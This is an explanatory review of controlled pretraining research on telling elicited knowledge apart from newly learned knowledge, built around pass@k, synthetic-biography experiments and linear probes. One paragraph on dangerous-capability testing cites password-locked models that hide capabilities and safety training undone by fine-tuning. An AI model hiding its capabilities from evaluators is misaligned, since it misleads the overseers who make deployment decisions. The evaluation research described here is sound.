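# Controlled pretraining experiments: testing language models whose prior knowledge is known

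## Why a model's prior knowledge must be known

In a controlled pretraining experiment, researchers study a language model knowing what its training text contained. In most such studies, they write the text themselves, add invented facts to it or remove a subject from it, and then train a model from scratch. They do this to distinguish two effects of further training. One is elicitation, which brings out knowledge or skill the model already has, and the other is new learning, which supplies knowledge or skill it lacked. Both raise the model's score. Most large models learn from enormous collections of web text, and *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell which effect has occurred when nobody knows what a model has already been trained on.

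### How developers train and score language models

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The result is called a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with three more, as in an exam paper, even when it could have produced the answer.

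Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, targeted dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those answers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without showing it example answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem. A program scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, either by comparing the final answer with the known solution or by running the generated code against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

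Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on a single attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems. To estimate it, researchers usually draw more than k attempts per problem and calculate how often a random selection of k of them would include a correct one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses 256 attempts and reports the whole curve of pass@k against k, because pass@1 and the score at high k can move in opposite directions. Models with the same pass@1 can also differ widely at higher k. For example, a model with a 20% chance on every problem has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of 89%, while a model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the others scores 20% at every k.

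Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test which problems a base model could already solve. They reasoned that if the base model solves a problem in any of a few hundred attempts, later training did not create that ability. But a model can also succeed by guessing. On a four-choice question, blind guessing produces at least one correct answer in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of 25 school-level maths problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correct answer supported by valid reasoning.

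### One gain, two explanations

Suppose a model answers 20% of the questions on a chemistry test correctly. Researchers then fine-tune it on 500 other chemistry questions with answers, and its score rises to 80%.

One explanation is elicitation. The pretraining corpus contained chemistry textbooks, the model learned from them, and the 500 examples only showed it what kind of response the test requires. The other explanation is new learning. The corpus contained little chemistry, and the model learned the necessary rules from the 500 examples. The two scores fit both explanations equally well. More measurements of the same kind do not help much, since accuracy can rise with the number of examples in either case. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) add in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two cases can start from the same score, because a model may behave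 the same way before training on the examples whether it has a latent capability or lacks it.

It is tempting to think that a very large gain must be new learning. The mathematics of reinforcement learning suggests otherwise. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, consider the common setup in which training rewards good answers and also penalises the model for moving away from the base model. For two possible answers a and b, the optimum of that objective satisfies

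log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

where p₀ is an answer's probability under the base model, q its probability after training, R its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Take a correct answer that the base model gives once for every thousand wrong ones, with a reward of 1 against 0. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The correct answer goes from 0.1% of responses to about 96%, and all that training has done is reweight answers that the base model could already produce. With β at 0.2 the multiplier is only about 148 and the wrong answer still dominates, so a modest change in the settings can look like the sudden arrival of an ability.

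Li and Liu propose to distinguish elicitation from creation using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Elicitation makes behaviours in the set more likely, and creation changes the set. This definition is sensible, but it does not settle individual cases. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so the boundary depends on how many attempts are allowed, and Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimator.

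A dispute over Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows the problem. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems using random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. With correct rewards, it rose by 29.1 points. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement had to come from something already in the model, but it was unclear what.

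Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the test problems were in the pretraining text. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, both models scored zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any corpus. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond the base model's own ceiling, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. They also found another cause for some of the original improvement. The base model did much worse when its prompts came in the official chat format, and much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to the score it reached without that format.

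This is good but indirect evidence of contamination, because the contents of the corpus are inferred from the model's behaviour. Two rival explanations remain. The first is that clipping, a technical limit on the size of each training update, amplifies the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. The second is the model's general strength, and the argument for it is that the clipping effect is too small and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Checking the Checkers* treats the matter as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

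### Consequences for evaluation and for weak supervision

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, and a test that fails to bring out what a model can do, a problem called under-elicitation, makes the model look safer than it is. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits a capability if it responds well to representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would bring out such responses. They warn that confusing the two could lead to catastrophic decisions about deployment. Fine-tuning is one of the main remedies for under-elicitation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies covered by the EU's AI Act, asks developers to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and lists fine-tuning among the ways to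 do it.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new capabilities as well as reveal ones it already has. If a model gives useful help with a dangerous task only after an evaluator has fine-tuned it, the evaluator needs to know whether the model already had the capability or learned it from the fine-tuning data. Donoway and colleagues explain that this matters because people with few resources may be able to unlock a latent capability with little data and computing power. Teaching a new capability takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. Many studies have also reversed safety training with a little fine-tuning, but Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is not always clear whether the fine-tuning uncovered a hidden capability or taught it again.

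The question of what a model already knows also arises in weak supervision. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using weaker models as stand-ins for the human supervisors. They fine-tuned strong models on the weaker models' labels, including the errors, and the strong models became more accurate than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues had hoped the strong model would outperform its supervisor because they expected it to know the task already, so that the weak labels would only have to elicit that knowledge.

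Burns and colleagues warn that pretraining leakage could make their results too optimistic. The tested tasks may already have appeared in the pretraining text, at least indirectly, for example as questions on online forums or as slight rewordings of the task. They think GPT-4's corpus very likely contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of their test sets. If so, human writers had in effect already shown the strong model how to do the task well. A superhuman system would have no such examples for the abilities that matter most, so those abilities might be harder to elicit. Apart from one small experiment with image models, they left the problem to others.

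Pretraining leakage is broader than the copied test problems that Wu and colleagues looked for, and it is harder to remove. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) considered filtering test questions out of web text and retraining. They rejected the idea because a filter that removes "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" can miss a related question about where Lincoln grew up, or the same question in French or with broken grammar.

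### The logic of a controlled experiment

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the pretraining text, so they know whether it contained the target knowledge. This is the ground truth. In the cleanest version, they train two models in the same way on corpora that differ only in the target knowledge. They then fine-tune both and apply a diagnostic, a measurement that is supposed to show whether a gain came from eliciting existing knowledge or from new learning. Candidate diagnostics include pass@k before fine-tuning and excess description length, an information measure that Donoway and colleagues propose. Each result falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the knowledge was in the pretraining text and whether the diagnostic indicates elicitation or new learning.

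| Ground truth | Diagnostic's verdict: "elicited" | Diagnostic's verdict: "learned" |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge present in the pretraining text | Correct | Error: false learning |
| Knowledge absent from the pretraining text | Error: false elicitation | Correct |

In false learning, an evaluator credits the fine-tuning data with knowledge the model already had, and so underestimates how easily someone else could elicit it. In false elicitation, the evaluator credits the model with knowledge that came from the fine-tuning data. This is the more dangerous mistake in work on weak supervision, because it suggests that weak labels will also succeed on tasks where the supervisor has nothing to teach.

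A useful diagnostic has to work both when the model's pretraining corpus contained the knowledge and when it did not. One that always returned "elicited" would be right about every model in the first case and wrong about every model in the second. Pass@k can make both kinds of error. Lucky guesses can make it report elicitation when the knowledge was absent, and it can report learning when the model had the knowledge but rarely produced it. Researchers usually cannot tell which case applies to an ordinary commercial model, so they cannot count either error.

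### Present, stored and usable

The table treats knowledge as present in or absent from the corpus. Whether the model stored that knowledge and whether it can use it are separate questions.

Allen-Zhu and Li use Lincoln's birthplace to illustrate the difference between storing a fact and being able to use it. A model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" exactly as its training text did, yet fail when asked which city Lincoln was born in. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case where a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts, so no practical number of samples would have revealed that knowledge.

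Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether 13 models had encoded 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and could recall them. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer all four questions about it, which varied the wording and asked for the fact in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when answering without intermediate reasoning. Across the study, reasoning before answering let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues had no access to the training corpora, so they had to assume that the corpora contained these facts. The assumption is reasonable because they chose Wikipedia, which developers are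 likely to include.

These distinctions complicate the four cells. If a corpus mentions a fact once and the model never stores it, fine-tuning on that fact teaches it something new. The verdict "learned" is then correct, but the table counts it as an error. Researchers therefore need a separate check of whether the model stored the fact. They can, for example, ask the model to complete the original sentence, or train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a fact from the model's internal activations. A model may also answer correctly about a fact that its corpus never stated, because it inferred the answer from other facts.

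### The range of designs

The available designs differ in how much the researchers control. Researchers have the most control over fully synthetic corpora, such as invented biographies, because they produce every sentence. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out an advantage of such biographies: no fact in them follows from any other, so a model cannot reach a correct answer by reasoning. Researchers have less control with planted facts, which they invent and insert into an otherwise ordinary corpus. They know how often each fact appears but have little control over the text around it. Other researchers restrict the whole corpus to a limited body of text, as Li and colleagues did with material suited to American elementary schools, or remove a single subject and keep the rest. Both approaches depend on the quality of a filter, and the usual worry is leakage in a second sense,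 that target knowledge survives the filtering. A knowledge cutoff, the date after which no text is supposed to appear in the corpus, gives weaker control because it excludes later events but not the older ideas that might help a model work them out. Researchers have the least control when they take a model whose developers have published its entire corpus and search that corpus for the knowledge in question. They control nothing about the training, but they can study a model built for ordinary use.

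## Synthetic biographies: when stored facts can be extracted

Experiments with invented biographies show most clearly that a model can store a fact without being able to use it. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on text about 100,000 invented people. The pretraining text contained every fact they later asked about, so a wrong answer could not be due to a fact missing from that text.

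### The experiment

Each person has six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Allen-Zhu and Li drew the first five independently at random, choosing among 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 companies, and always set the work city to the city of the employer's headquarters. They prepared about 50 sentence templates for each attribute. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, always in the same order. The first sentence gives the person's full name, and the others use a pronoun.

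One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The next five sentences cover her childhood in Princeton, her time at MIT, her degree in communications, her job at Meta Platforms and her workplace in Menlo Park. The test has one question for each attribute, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" An answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly.

The main model was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. After about 540 passes through the biographies, its accuracy at predicting the words that state the attributes was above 99%. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on the questions and answers for half of the people, to show it what the questions look like, and tested it on the other half. The model had seen the tested people only in biographies, so it had to extract the answers from what it had stored.

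The model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. But full fine-tuning brought it close to 100% on the people in the fine-tuning half, so it could handle the question format.

Accuracy varied widely between the attributes in this average, reaching 33% on birth date. A model that always answered New York would score 13.7% on work city, because many of the companies have their headquarters there. If the fine-tuned model scored about the same on work city, it averaged only about 3% on the other four attributes.

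Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the result for birth date to its position. It always comes right after the name, so the model has only the name to predict it from. By the time the model reaches the employer, it has also read the birth date, birth city, university and major. There are 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities, so birth date and birth city together almost always identify one person out of 100,000. The model can therefore learn to predict the employer from the earlier attributes without ever connecting it to the name, which is all that a question supplies. Linear probes on the model's activations support this explanation. The explanation accounts for the gap between birth date and the other attributes, but not for why the result for birth date is only a third.

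Several checks rule out simpler causes. A model with 682 million parameters, nearly 7,000 for each person, also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried many settings of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of additional ones, in case full fine-tuning had overwritten the stored biographies. LoRA worked slightly better than full fine-tuning and produced the 9.7% result. The Llama architecture gave similar results.

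### Rewording and reordering the biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li next varied the pretraining text but kept the facts the same, which they call knowledge augmentation. They wrote several biographies of each person with different templates, shuffled the sentences, or replaced the pronouns with the person's full name. The table shows how well the models then answered questions about people who appeared in none of their training questions.

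| Pretraining text about the tested people | When the questions came | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | Fine-tuning | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | Fine-tuning | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | Fine-tuning | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | Fine-tuning | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | Fine-tuning | 96.6% |
| One biography, fixed order | During pretraining | 86.6% |
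| One shuffled biography, with "celebrities" in the corpus | Fine-tuning | 86.8% |

Training length stayed the same, so a model with five biographies per person saw each version about a fifth as often, and more exposure cannot explain the rise to 96.6%. When the employer sometimes comes first and sometimes last, the model cannot rely on earlier attributes to predict the employer, and only the name is always available.

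Varying the order of sentences mattered more than varying their wording in these runs. Five orders of the same sentences gave 70%, while five wordings in the same order gave 41%. Shuffling the sentences only once made results worse. Each person still had only one text, and for most people the birth date no longer followed the name.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) suggests that the damage from uniform text lies at least partly in the embeddings, which turn words into the vectors a model computes with. Models trained on text with little variety generalised poorly. But when the researchers gave a new model the embeddings from a model trained on varied text, the rest of the new model could learn a solution that generalised, even from the same uniform text.

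The 9.7% result is a clear case of under-elicitation. An evaluator who judged the model by its score after fine-tuning would have concluded that it had never seen most of the facts.

### Questions during pretraining, and the effect of celebrities

A single biography per person is enough in what Allen-Zhu and Li call mixed training, where the model sees everyone's biographies and questions about half of the people together from the start. Accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6% when each person had one biography with the facts in a fixed order, and 77.7% with more natural biographies written by a Llama model.

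Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to "studying to pass the test". A student might start with past exam papers and then look up the answers in the textbook. Similarly, the model first learned the answers for the people whose questions were in the training text, which helped it memorise their biographies. It later learned the other people's biographies and began to answer questions about them.

The result is more impressive than the comparison suggests, because the model had seen no questions about the tested people and so had to extract their facts from their biographies. Mixed training also favored direct links between names and attributes while the model was still learning the biographies. However, the training mix was far from that of ordinary pretraining. Questions made up 80% of the text, and a higher share of questions gave better results, while Allen-Zhu and Li note that only 2% of Llama's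 training text came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

They also found that training on varied text about some people helps a model answer questions about others. They added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, to a corpus in which the original 100,000 people had one shuffled biography each. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. With the Llama-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

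The celebrities' biographies had to resemble those of the other people. Wikipedia articles and books did not have the same effect, and the celebrity biographies helped less when the other people's sentences kept a fixed order or repeated the full name. Even so, the finding limits how far the 9.7% result applies to ordinary models, because web text describes many real people repeatedly and in different ways, which may make facts about obscure people easier to extract too.

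### How recall develops during pretraining

*How do language models learn facts?* offers a partial explanation for the celebrity effect. Zucchet and colleagues adapted the biographies to measure recall throughout training. They always put the name and the attribute type before the answer, and tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person.

The model learned in three phases. First, it quickly learned which cities, universities and companies were common overall. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level of an ideal model that knew nothing about any individual. Finally, it began to link people to their own attributes. The length of the flat phase grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

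The model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word when it predicts the next one, were still changing during that phase. Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of these patterns, then trained a new model from scratch with them in place of its own. When the patterns came from after the flat phase, the new model's training had no flat phase. The researchers think the model spends this time learning to draw on the name, and that until it does, its errors adjust the wrong parts of the network.

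If some people appear much more often than others, the model gets through this phase sooner. Zucchet and colleagues think celebrities help in the same way, by letting the model develop a mechanism for recalling facts about a few people it sees often and then use it for everyone. However, the model learns rare people more slowly. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards gave better results than a fixed mixture. The celebrity effect may be larger in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment because each of their other people had a single biography that was repeated many times, while Zucchet and colleagues never repeated a biography.

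### What fails even when extraction works

Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* starts with models that had learned from five varied biographies of each person and could state birth dates and majors almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned these models on questions that required a small extra step, again holding back half of the people for testing.

Some failures came from word order in the original text. A model could give a full birth date and still do badly when asked only for the year, which comes last in the American format. If the biographies always mentioned the employer before the work city, the model could name the employer and then the city, but its accuracy fell sharply when it had to name the city first.

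Models also did poorly on simple judgements about stored facts. Deciding whether someone was born in an even-numbered month only requires sorting 12 months into two groups, but after fine-tuning on 10,000 people, accuracy was about 76%, against 50% for guessing. A model fine-tuned on 50,000 people to judge which of two people had the higher-ranked major was right 53.9% of the time, close to chance. Accuracy rose to 99.6% when the model wrote out the two majors first. Training on examples with these written-out steps did not help when the model had to answer without them.

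In reverse lookup, the models had near-zero accuracy when given all six attributes and asked only for the person's first name. Neither mixed training nor the most varied biographies changed this. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the pretraining text to put some attributes before the name, which meant the lookup was no longer in reverse. A model that reads in both directions was not a solution. The one they had tested in Part 3.1, which learns by filling in hidden words as Google's BERT does, did poorly even on forward questions about most attributes, because it learned to guess parts of an answer from each other, such as "Bellevue" from "WA", rather than from the name.

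Allen-Zhu and Li found similar weaknesses in GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. They take this to suggest that larger models will not overcome the problem. This evidence is much weaker than the controlled results, since they did not know GPT-4's training text and last tested the model in May 2024. GPT-4 could also find the previous verse of the Bible by writing down the verse number and subtracting one. They therefore suggest adding line numbers and reversed versions of the text to important documents, or letting the model search the documents when it answers.

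These results make it harder to test whether a model already has some knowledge. The same stored birth date can look fully available, partly available or absent, depending on whether the tester asks for the date, the year or the person born on that day.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can also make recall worse. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, performance on the people from pretraining collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing pretraining biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning only on people from the pretraining text did not cause this drop.

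The models' attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, so they could apparently still look up the name. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the new facts disrupted the old ones in the feed-forward layers, which hold associations between names and attributes. A tiny network without attention reproduced the main effects. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also treats the false statements that models make after such training as a form of forgetting. In its experiments, a model is fine-tuned on a mix of well-known and unknown facts, then tested on other facts that it knew well beforehand.

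Fine-tuning on facts can do harm even when the model has already seen them in pretraining. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, built a simplified corpus in which each fact is a sequence of three symbols for a subject, a relation and an answer. Some subjects appeared far more often than others. Fine-tuning introduced a new symbol that stood for a question, and every fact used for fine-tuning or testing had appeared in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the most common subjects gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the rarest. The gap persisted even when the model could complete all of the facts in their original form, though more pretraining narrowed it.

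Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a mathematical analysis of a very small model. To answer a question about someone's occupation, the model can draw on the person's name or on the question itself, which suggests common answers such as "actor". They define a fact's salience, S, as the score that the model's stored weights give to the correct answer when it reads the name. The model answers incorrectly when

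attention on the name ≤ d / S

where d is a constant. A fact with high salience survives even if the model pays little attention to the name, and a weakly stored one does not.

Each fine-tuning example then shifts the model's attention towards whichever part of the prompt better predicts the answer. That part is the name when the question is about a famous actor, but it may be the word "occupation" when the actor is obscure. The shift also affects how the model answers the same kind of question about other people. Fine-tuning on obscure people can therefore keep the model from recalling facts about others that it still stores.

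To test this in a real model, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on questions whose answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor", then tested it on questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after fine-tuning on questions about well-known subjects, 37.4% after fine-tuning on questions about obscure ones, and 20.1% without fine-tuning. The well-known subjects helped most on the less popular test questions, which rules out similarity between the training and test questions as the explanation. On history questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, accuracy was 61.4% after training on the better-known half of the data and 58.8% after training on the full dataset. These results support the theory, but Ghosal and colleagues had to use Wikipedia page counts or the models' own predictions to estimate how well the models had stored each fact.

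In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) turned the finding into a training method. They rewrote fine-tuning answers to keep only claims that the base model could recall consistently. This reduced factual errors in Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B and largely preserved their general abilities.

A low score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect the fine-tuning examples as much as the model's knowledge. Two evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model even if their examples were equally accurate.

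### Structures that let new facts generalise

Pretraining also affects what a model can do with facts it learns later. A model fine-tuned on the statement that John Doe lives in Tokyo may then answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. To explain this, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) propose in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* that some parts of the network recognise John Doe, others store the new link to Tokyo, and others turn Tokyo into Japanese. In their account, fine-tuning adds only the link to Tokyo, and the rest comes from pretraining.

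They measured success by the rank of the correct answer among the candidates, with 0 as the best. Without fine-tuning on the new facts, the average rank was about 9. They then fine-tuned OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, with some layers frozen. When they froze the first 24, the model still learned where John Doe lived, but the average rank for the language question was 6.50, compared with 0 when all layers could change. Freezing the last eight layers hardly affected answers to this question. It did worsen answers to questions in which the new fact came second, as when the model learns that John Doe is mayor of Tokyo and must name the mayor of the city with the Sensoji temple. A model can therefore learn a fact perfectly and still be unable to use it, depending on which layers store the fact.

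Feng and colleagues think a model builds these structures when it meets a consequence of a fact it already knows. To test this, they assigned an animal to each city and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained the model on both kinds of statement and later taught it new "dax" facts about other people. If the original "dax" facts had come before their "wug" consequences, or mixed in with them, the model could work out the consequences of the new facts. It did much worse if all the consequences had come first, even though it had learned the same statements.

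They also isolated the change in the model's weights that came from learning the consequences, and added it to a second model that had learned different facts about the same people. This improved the average rank of the consequences of the second model's facts from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, they added the change from training on the consequences alone, which improved the rank only to 8.38. The transferred weights therefore contained a general way of getting from the city to the animal, though they also carried over some of the original answers. The order effect also appeared in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

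Even among facts that a model can recall, some are a better basis for new learning than others. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and taught models that Paris goes with "crab", without mentioning continents. They checked whether the models gave the same animal for Munich, which is also in Europe, and repeated the test with 70 kinds of fact and 11 models. The best predictor of success was how easily a linear probe could read the original fact before fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The model's ability to recall that fact was a weaker predictor. This evidence is correlational, but like the biography experiments, it suggests that how a model stores a fact matters as well as whether it stores it.

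### Whether fine-tuning comes too late

Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to rewrite important but rare text before pretraining, because fixing the problem in fine-tuning is often "too late". Their experiments support this only for supervised fine-tuning on short, direct answers, and only when the model has seen one fixed version of each biography and no people who were covered more thoroughly. They varied model size, pretraining length and fine-tuning settings, but always used this kind of fine-tuning.

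*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that a simple model can extract facts it did not revisit in fine-tuning, provided that the fine-tuning examples cover enough of the wordings used in pretraining. Extraction can fail if the number of examples times the number of wordings per fact is at most on the order of the total number of wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li had 50,000 people in fine-tuning and about 50 wordings per attribute, which seems like enough, but their model still failed. The theory assumes that the model stores each answer with its subject and relation. Their model had apparently stored most attributes with the preceding ones, so covering the wordings was not enough.

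Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tested the "too late" claim more directly and got the opposite result. They made existing models memorise invented facts in one fixed form, with a meaningless symbol between the two names, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on ordinary questions about 50 of the 100 facts of each type. After one pass, it answered 76% of questions about the other facts correctly. For facts about authors, fine-tuning on a single example was enough for about 76% accuracy on new wordings. More thorough memorisation improved later extraction, and the general pattern held in eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

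Two differences from the biography experiment probably explain the disagreement. Wu, Das and colleagues put the answer directly after the name and the symbol, so their models had no earlier attributes to rely on. Their models had also already learned from ordinary web text, which may have taught them how to recall facts, as the celebrity data did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. Repeating a fact in a single form therefore makes it inaccessible only if the model also has an easier way to predict it than from the name.

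Allen-Zhu and Li did not try letting the model write something before it answers. A model that can predict the biographies almost perfectly should be able to start from "Anya Briar Forger", recite the whole text and find the employer in it. Part 3.2 shows that writing out a fact helps with later steps, but the models there could already extract the fact. Studies of ordinary models also suggest that this might work. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning first helps recall, and in *Thinking to Recall* (2026) the advantage of reasoning persisted or grew with more attempts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, models do not reason about recall questions as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning improves their reasoning on these questions.

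Reinforcement learning can improve direct answers too. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers to factual questions and did not let them reason first. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 30.2% to 46.4%, while supervised fine-tuning resulted in 29.5%. The original model could usually produce the same answers within 256 attempts, so most of the gain came from making rare correct answers common. Training gave no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, whose questions the models almost never answered correctly.

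It is unclear whether this would make the facts in the single biographies extractable. Yang and colleagues used ordinary models, so they did not know which facts the pretraining text contained or how it presented them. Lucky guesses would also be a problem, because with 263 companies to choose from, random guessing would produce the right employer at least once in 128 attempts about 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning might then reward lucky guesses about the people in training without improving recall about anyone else.

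A third option is to continue pretraining the model on new text. According to *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026), this raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests by 9.4% to 14.1%, while longer supervised fine-tuning made little difference. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that continuing to train directly on a small set of documents is ineffective, and proposes first using a model to turn them into a larger and more varied corpus. This is similar to Allen-Zhu and Li's remedy, but applied after the original pretraining.

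However, both studies aimed to add knowledge that the models lacked. If researchers rewrote Anya Forger's biography and trained the model on the new version, a correct answer would not show that the original copy had become accessible, because the model could have learned the fact from the rewrite. A fairer test would be to train the model on rewritten biographies of half the people and ask it about the other half. That would amount to introducing the celebrities after pretraining, which Allen-Zhu and Li did not try.

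## Linear probes and question answering as measures of planted knowledge

A wrong answer after fine-tuning can mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact where the question doesn't trigger recall. Linear probes help separate these cases because researchers can use them to look for the fact in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads, without relying on its written answers. Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes on the biography models to find where the facts were stored.

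### How a linear probe works

To test whether a model's activations contain a person's employer, researchers give the model a text about that person and record the last layer's activations at a chosen word. In the main biography model, these activations are a list of 768 numbers. The researchers pair the list with the name of the correct employer and do the same for many other people.

They then train a classifier on these pairs. It computes a score for each of the 263 companies,

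scores = Wh + b

where h is the list of 768 activations, W holds 768 weights for each company and b adds one constant per company. The company with the highest score is the probe's answer. Finally, the researchers test the classifier on people who were not in its training data.

A linear probe is a weighted sum, which can compute little by itself, so if it predicts the employers of new people correctly, the model itself must have connected those people to their employers. The test is especially strict for the invented biographies because their employers are random. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the probes on half of the people, and a probe can't use what it learned about them to infer where anyone in the other half works.

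The probes are only nearly linear, because they include a small trained update to the embeddings, meant to help the model adjust to the new task. The rest of the network stays frozen. The update has about 102,000 trainable parameters in one type of probe and 816,000 in the other. The altered embeddings pass through the whole network, so the output is no longer a simple weighted sum of the original activations. This matters little for the conclusions, since larger updates proved unnecessary and the probes that failed did so even with the update. Training the attention weights as well did not significantly help.

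### Reading facts at set positions in a biography

Allen-Zhu and Li's position probe reads the activations at six points in a biography, each just before the first mention of an attribute. At each point, they train separate classifiers to predict the attributes still to come.

Take Anya Forger's biography in the basic version, with one text per person and a fixed order. By the words "She completed her education with a focus on", the model has read her name, birth date, birth city and university. The probe's accuracy for employers at this point is 2.4%, against 1.5% for always guessing the most common answer. The model then reads her major and the words "She had a professional role at", and accuracy jumps to 99.5%. (These figures count only the first piece of each answer, such as the first word of a company's name.)

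Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model has learned that someone born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta Platforms. It has not learned that Anya Forger works there, so her name alone is not enough to retrieve her employer.

The jump alone does not prove this, because the model might link the name directly to the employer but not use that link until the sentence calls for an employer. But another model was trained on five wordings of each biography, with the full name in every sentence and the employer also always fifth. In that model, the probe could read the employer with 98.1% accuracy before any attribute had appeared, so a fixed order does not by itself keep the employer out of the early activations.

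Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea of a chain more directly by grouping the sentences into pairs and shuffling the order of the pairs. Within the pairs, the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city. The probe predicted the later attribute in a pair much better once the model had read the earlier one. Giving each person more biographies weakened this dependence but did not remove it.

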